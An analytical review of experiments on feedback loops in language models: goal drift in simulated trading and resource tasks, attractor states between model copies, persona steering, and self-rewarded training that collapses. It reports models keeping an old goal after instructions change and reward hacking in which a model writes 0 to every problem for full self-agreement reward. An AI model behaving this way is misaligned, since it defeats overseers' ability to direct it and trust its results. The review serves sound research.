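| 5 | 6 and 4 | 134 | 146 |
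| 6 | 7 and 3 | 141 | 149 |
| 7 | 8 and 2 | 149 | 151 |
| 8 | 9 and 1 | 158 | 152 |
| 11 | 10 and 0 | 186 | 154 |
| 100 | 10 and 0 | 1,076 | 154 |

Favouring A was sensible at first because A started behind, but the model kept doing so after the totals were almost equal at step 7, until B got nothing. By the paper's formulas, the ten units it gave A at the last step earned 0.94 points but would have earned 6.3 if given to B, and the imbalance reduced the score by another 460 points.

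The task therefore had diminishing returns and a steep penalty, but neither stopped the drift. One reason is that the rewards were only numbers in the text and did not train the model, so they could affect it only if it read and acted on them. In homeostatic reward theory, satiation is part of the animal, but here it was part of the scoring. Both models usually succeeded when they had only one level to look after, including the waiting this sometimes required, so the failure wasn't simply a lack of understanding.

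Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may imitate their own recent actions, fall back on maximizing when uncertain, or treat rewards as if they simply added up, so that concentrating on one seems good enough. Long repetition may also shift the model's internal state.

Continuing a number sequence can account for a rise from 15 units to 325, but plain copying can't. The additions went 15, 20, 25, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's choices went 6–4, 7–3, 8–2, 9–1, 10–0, where they reached the limit of ten units. In another run, GPT-4o mini's additions to one level fell from 10 to 3 one unit at a time, while that level was more than 200 above its target and the right addition was zero. A general urge to maximize would not produce that countdown. It also fits badly with a harvesting task in which GPT-4o mini took 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation while the stock was at its maximum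 of 20, though the rules would have let it take 5 at every step indefinitely.

If this is right, the drift is feedback narrowing within a single context, because each new number makes the pattern clearer and more likely to continue. This explanation accounts better for why a drift continues than for why it starts. Claude 3.5 Haiku also took too much in the harvesting task, so a tendency to maximize may still have contributed. A simple test would be to hide the history, which the tasks don't need, and see whether the drift stops.

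The paper gives no overall failure rates, and some runs went well throughout. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, adds that models which started maximizing usually did not recover. In the task with two totals, a hint that balance was beneficial helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still ended one hinted run with totals of 125 and 1,105. The failures did not carry over into the next run, so they are evidence of how the models handle a long history, not of what they value.

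### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested more directly whether an agent follows its goal or its own history. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), they told the model either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. A drift score of 0 meant the model invested as it did without distractions, and 1 was the worst possible score.

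In some runs, news stories and emails from investors argued for the other goal. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They fell sharply when the prompt also told the model to ignore emissions. These runs are weak evidence about what happens without correction, because outside pressure pushed the models off course.

Other runs involved no persuasion. The model had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions on its own. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps. All the models were better at buying the right new stocks than at selling the wrong old ones.

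To explain the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single word fragment. Most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the text was not the cause. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. They take this as a sign that models match the patterns in their history, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A model that copies gibberish instead of trading also gets a high drift score, even if it has not adopted another goal.

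The original result mostly did not replicate in newer models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, using a strongly worded prompt, and all the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. In some cases the model named the right goal and bought the right stocks but kept the wrong ones it had inherited. Part of this was confusion, because GPT-5-mini recovered fully once the prompt said that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

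A model that continues the pattern of its earlier actions will appear committed to its goal as long as its instructions stay the same. Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, replacing the goal of profit with lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons in writing before it acts usually switched to the new goal. An observer who saw only the first 15 steps could not have told whether a model was pursuing profit because of its instructions or because it was repeating its earlier behavior.

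*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score combines. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from what the agent later reads. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent loses track of which things it refers to. Neither is a change of values in the sense that matters here. The goals in all these experiments came from a prompt, and Arike and colleagues leave open whether goals a model acquires in training would drift the same way.

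### Copies of a model in conversation

When two copies of one model talk to each other with no set topic, they have no task or person to bring up something new. Anthropic described such conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 in its Claude 4 system card, the safety report it published with the model in May 2025. The copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual themes, symbols and near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, an attractor being a state that a system tends towards from many starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) puts the share of such conversations at more than 90%. The pattern was rarer when Claude had a task or role, but about 13% of conversations in Anthropic's automated safety tests still reached this state within 50 turns.

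Later work found the pattern in models from other companies. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five conversations for each of seven models. In each conversation, copies of the model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and an open-ended prompt. Another model sorted each conversation into phases, and the last two phases counted as spiritual bliss.

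| Reached spiritual bliss in the first half and stayed there | Mostly stayed in earlier phases |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-4.1 nano |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | |

Two Anthropic models are in different columns, so the pattern doesn't automatically result from copies talking to each other or from Anthropic's general approach to training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is itself in the left-hand column, did the sorting, and it may classify different conversations as spiritual than a person would.

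One proposed explanation, which Ko and Geiping cite, is that each copy replies a little more warmly than its partner wrote. If every message were 5% more effusive than the one before, the sixtieth would be about 18 times as effusive as the first. A person who kept replying in her usual tone would interrupt this. The explanation doesn't account for why the models in the right-hand column avoid it.

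Ko and Geiping looked for a more general tendency. They had models debate 20 controversial topics with copies of themselves for 20 turns, converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and removed what messages on the same topic had in common. The conversations started close together and then separated, with each model ending in its own region. Runs in which both copies had neutral roles showed the same pattern, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places.

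Their main score for how distinct these regions are is less convincing than the repeated runs. The score is the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final messages. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models they list pass, but the formula can't give a result below 1. Two models with identical final messages would score 2, and four of the eight scored below 2.

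When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each tended to pull the other towards its own usual region. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, for instance by getting them to comment on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A different partner therefore provides a kind of pushback, but with its own bias, and may replace one habitual ending with another.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the models a survey about the world, placing each finished conversation before the questions. The models then described the world as better, safer, more interesting and more alive, which brought their answers closer to the human average. The models also agreed more often that truth and morality are relative. The open-ended prompt could explain some of this, but the conversations had a larger effect than the prompt alone.

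After these conversations, models that had often complied with dangerous requests did so less, especially if the conversation had ended in spiritual bliss. But most of the blissful conversations came from different models than the rest, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of bliss. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so the effect may come from having any long, stable conversation in the context.

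Nobody restricted these models' topics, yet their conversations narrowed to very few. This is weaker evidence of narrow interests than it would be in a person, because a language model's next message depends heavily on the messages before it, and the same model will discuss tax law in a new conversation. The experiments show where a conversation goes when nobody steers it. To show that a model values ending up there, researchers would have to find that it gives up other things to get there from a fresh start.

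### Holding a model near its usual character

Some researchers have tried to build the missing restoring force. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of language models while they played hundreds of different characters. The characters differed mainly along one direction in that activity, and at one end was the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. Models moved away from that end during long conversations. Ko and Geiping note that this happened particularly when models discussed their own nature or talked to emotionally vulnerable users. Pushing a model far from the assistant end often made it speak in a mystical, theatrical style, which suggests that spiritual bliss may be a drift of this kind.

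Lu and colleagues then limited the drift. They adjusted a model's activity along this direction only when it fell below its normal range, raising it to the bottom of that range. This roughly halved the rate of harmful replies to prompts designed to draw the model out of character, with little effect on its abilities.

The floor does for a running model roughly what the KL penalty does during training, but only while the developer keeps it running. It preserves the model's usual character, including its faults. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that several of their models became safer after long conversations, so leaving the usual character isn't always harmful.

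A supervisor can supply the correction instead. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a second model to monitor an agent and intervene when it strays from its task, for example by repeatedly searching for facts it has already found. The supervisor first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about whether to intervene, and writes an instruction only if the answer is likely yes. On seven sets of questions that required searching for information, it raised scores by 6.66 points with fewer than one intervention per task on average. At its most active setting, it raised them by 17.11 points.

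Without training, the same supervisor added only 1.84 points, and it made results worse in a team of five agents. So outside intervention does not automatically correct agents. Shen and colleagues made the supervisor useful by rewarding interventions that improved the final result, which required a score for each finished task. The problem they studied was wasted effort on a subgoal, which did not involve the agents' values.

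### Models that mark their own answers

The other experiments change the model itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without checking its answers against the correct ones. The model answered each problem 32 times, and every attempt that matched the most common answer earned a reward of 1.

This worked surprisingly well at first. Accuracy on new problems roughly doubled at its peak, and on two of three training sets it peaked as high as it did in training with correct answers. On the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy in training with correct answers kept rising. On the easier MATH set, accuracy also collapsed when training continued for more than two passes through the problems.

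A made-up example shows where the early gain comes from. Suppose a model faces 100 problems with two possible answers each. It answers 70 correctly 60% of the time and the other 30 correctly 40% of the time, so its accuracy is 54%. If training samples many answers to each problem and rewards the most common answer, accuracy moves towards 100% on the 70 problems and zero on the 30, so overall accuracy rises towards 70%. It can't rise further, because the most common answer to each of the other 30 is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

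That explains why the gains end, but accuracy on DAPO also fell steeply, because a model that writes the same answer to every problem always agrees with itself and gets the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues saw the reward jump just as accuracy collapsed, after which the model produced nearly random text followed by a standard final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) prints two answers from a smaller model at step 846, one to a problem about preparing a sugar solution and the other to a problem about the top speed of a wheel. The model works out 68.4 grams for the sugar and the correct formula for the wheel, then gives 0 as its final answer to both.

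Other laboratories have found similar results. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three methods in which a model rewards itself collapsed on two training sets, with models again often answering 0, while training on correct answers stayed stable. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement among a model's answers grew much faster when training used voting than when it used correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

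Rewarding confidence has a similar effect. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for assigning high probability to their own words, in three slightly different ways. Most models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, some to below where they started. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's results on 496 mathematics problems.

| Training steps | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format |
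|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but its counts by format add up to 261.) The early gain came almost entirely from presentation, since the model learned to put answers where the marking software looked for them. Its mathematics did not improve. Zhang and colleagues also found that words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer as training went on, and think the model stopped reconsidering its first ideas. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little even early in training, except for Qwen2.5-Math, which had extensive mathematical training and kept improving.

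A weak KL penalty, which lets a model move further from its starting point, may have made these collapses easier. Shafayat and colleagues set the penalty's strength, β, at 0.001, and Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.005, both below the usual range for training on human preferences. But He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with every reward of this kind that they tried. They concluded that the starting model, not engineering choices, determines when the collapse comes. They saw no collapse when training on small sets of problems, even if the model's most frequent answers were all wrong at the start. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse on a set of 30 problems, and suggest that the model soon settles on an answer to each problem and then has nothing left to learn.

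The best evidence that a loop caused the collapse comes from an experiment that removed the loop, as Roff did by mating crickets at random. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem before training began, stored the results, and trained on those fixed answers. Many of the answers must have been wrong, yet training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy, because the marks no longer changed with the model. Writing 0 everywhere earns nothing when the stored answers differ from problem to problem.

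Several other remedies delay or prevent the collapse:

- Checking progress against correct answers for just 1% of the DAPO problems showed when to stop, close to the peak on every test.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems avoided the collapse for at least three passes through them.
- *Co-rewarding* marks answers to a question by the vote on a reworded version of it. This kept training stable, whereas simply adding the reworded questions to the training set did not.
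- A method that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes watches for correct answers disappearing from the vote and steps in before a wrong majority takes hold.

The same survey points out that such safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward dependent on the model's own answers.

Of all the experiments with AI systems, this one comes closest to the definition of preference amplification. Giving the common answer earned a reward, which made that answer more common, and the change was in the weights, so a restart would not undo it. It still falls well short of a value taking over. The model that wrote 0 had worked out the right answers a few lines earlier, so it could still find them but had lost the habit of reporting them. Nobody tested whether it would give anything up to write 0, or how quickly training on correct answers would reverse the change.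 The researchers also chose the rule that rewarded agreement. An AI system that set its own rewards could enter the same loop without anyone choosing it, but no experiment here let a model do that.

In their early tests, he and colleagues found one kind of self-marking that let a model keep improving without collapsing. The model checks its answers on problems where checking is much easier than solving, so its mark depends on whether an answer works rather than on how often the model gives it. For example, it can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, without a person to correct it. Models have no comparable way to check their values.
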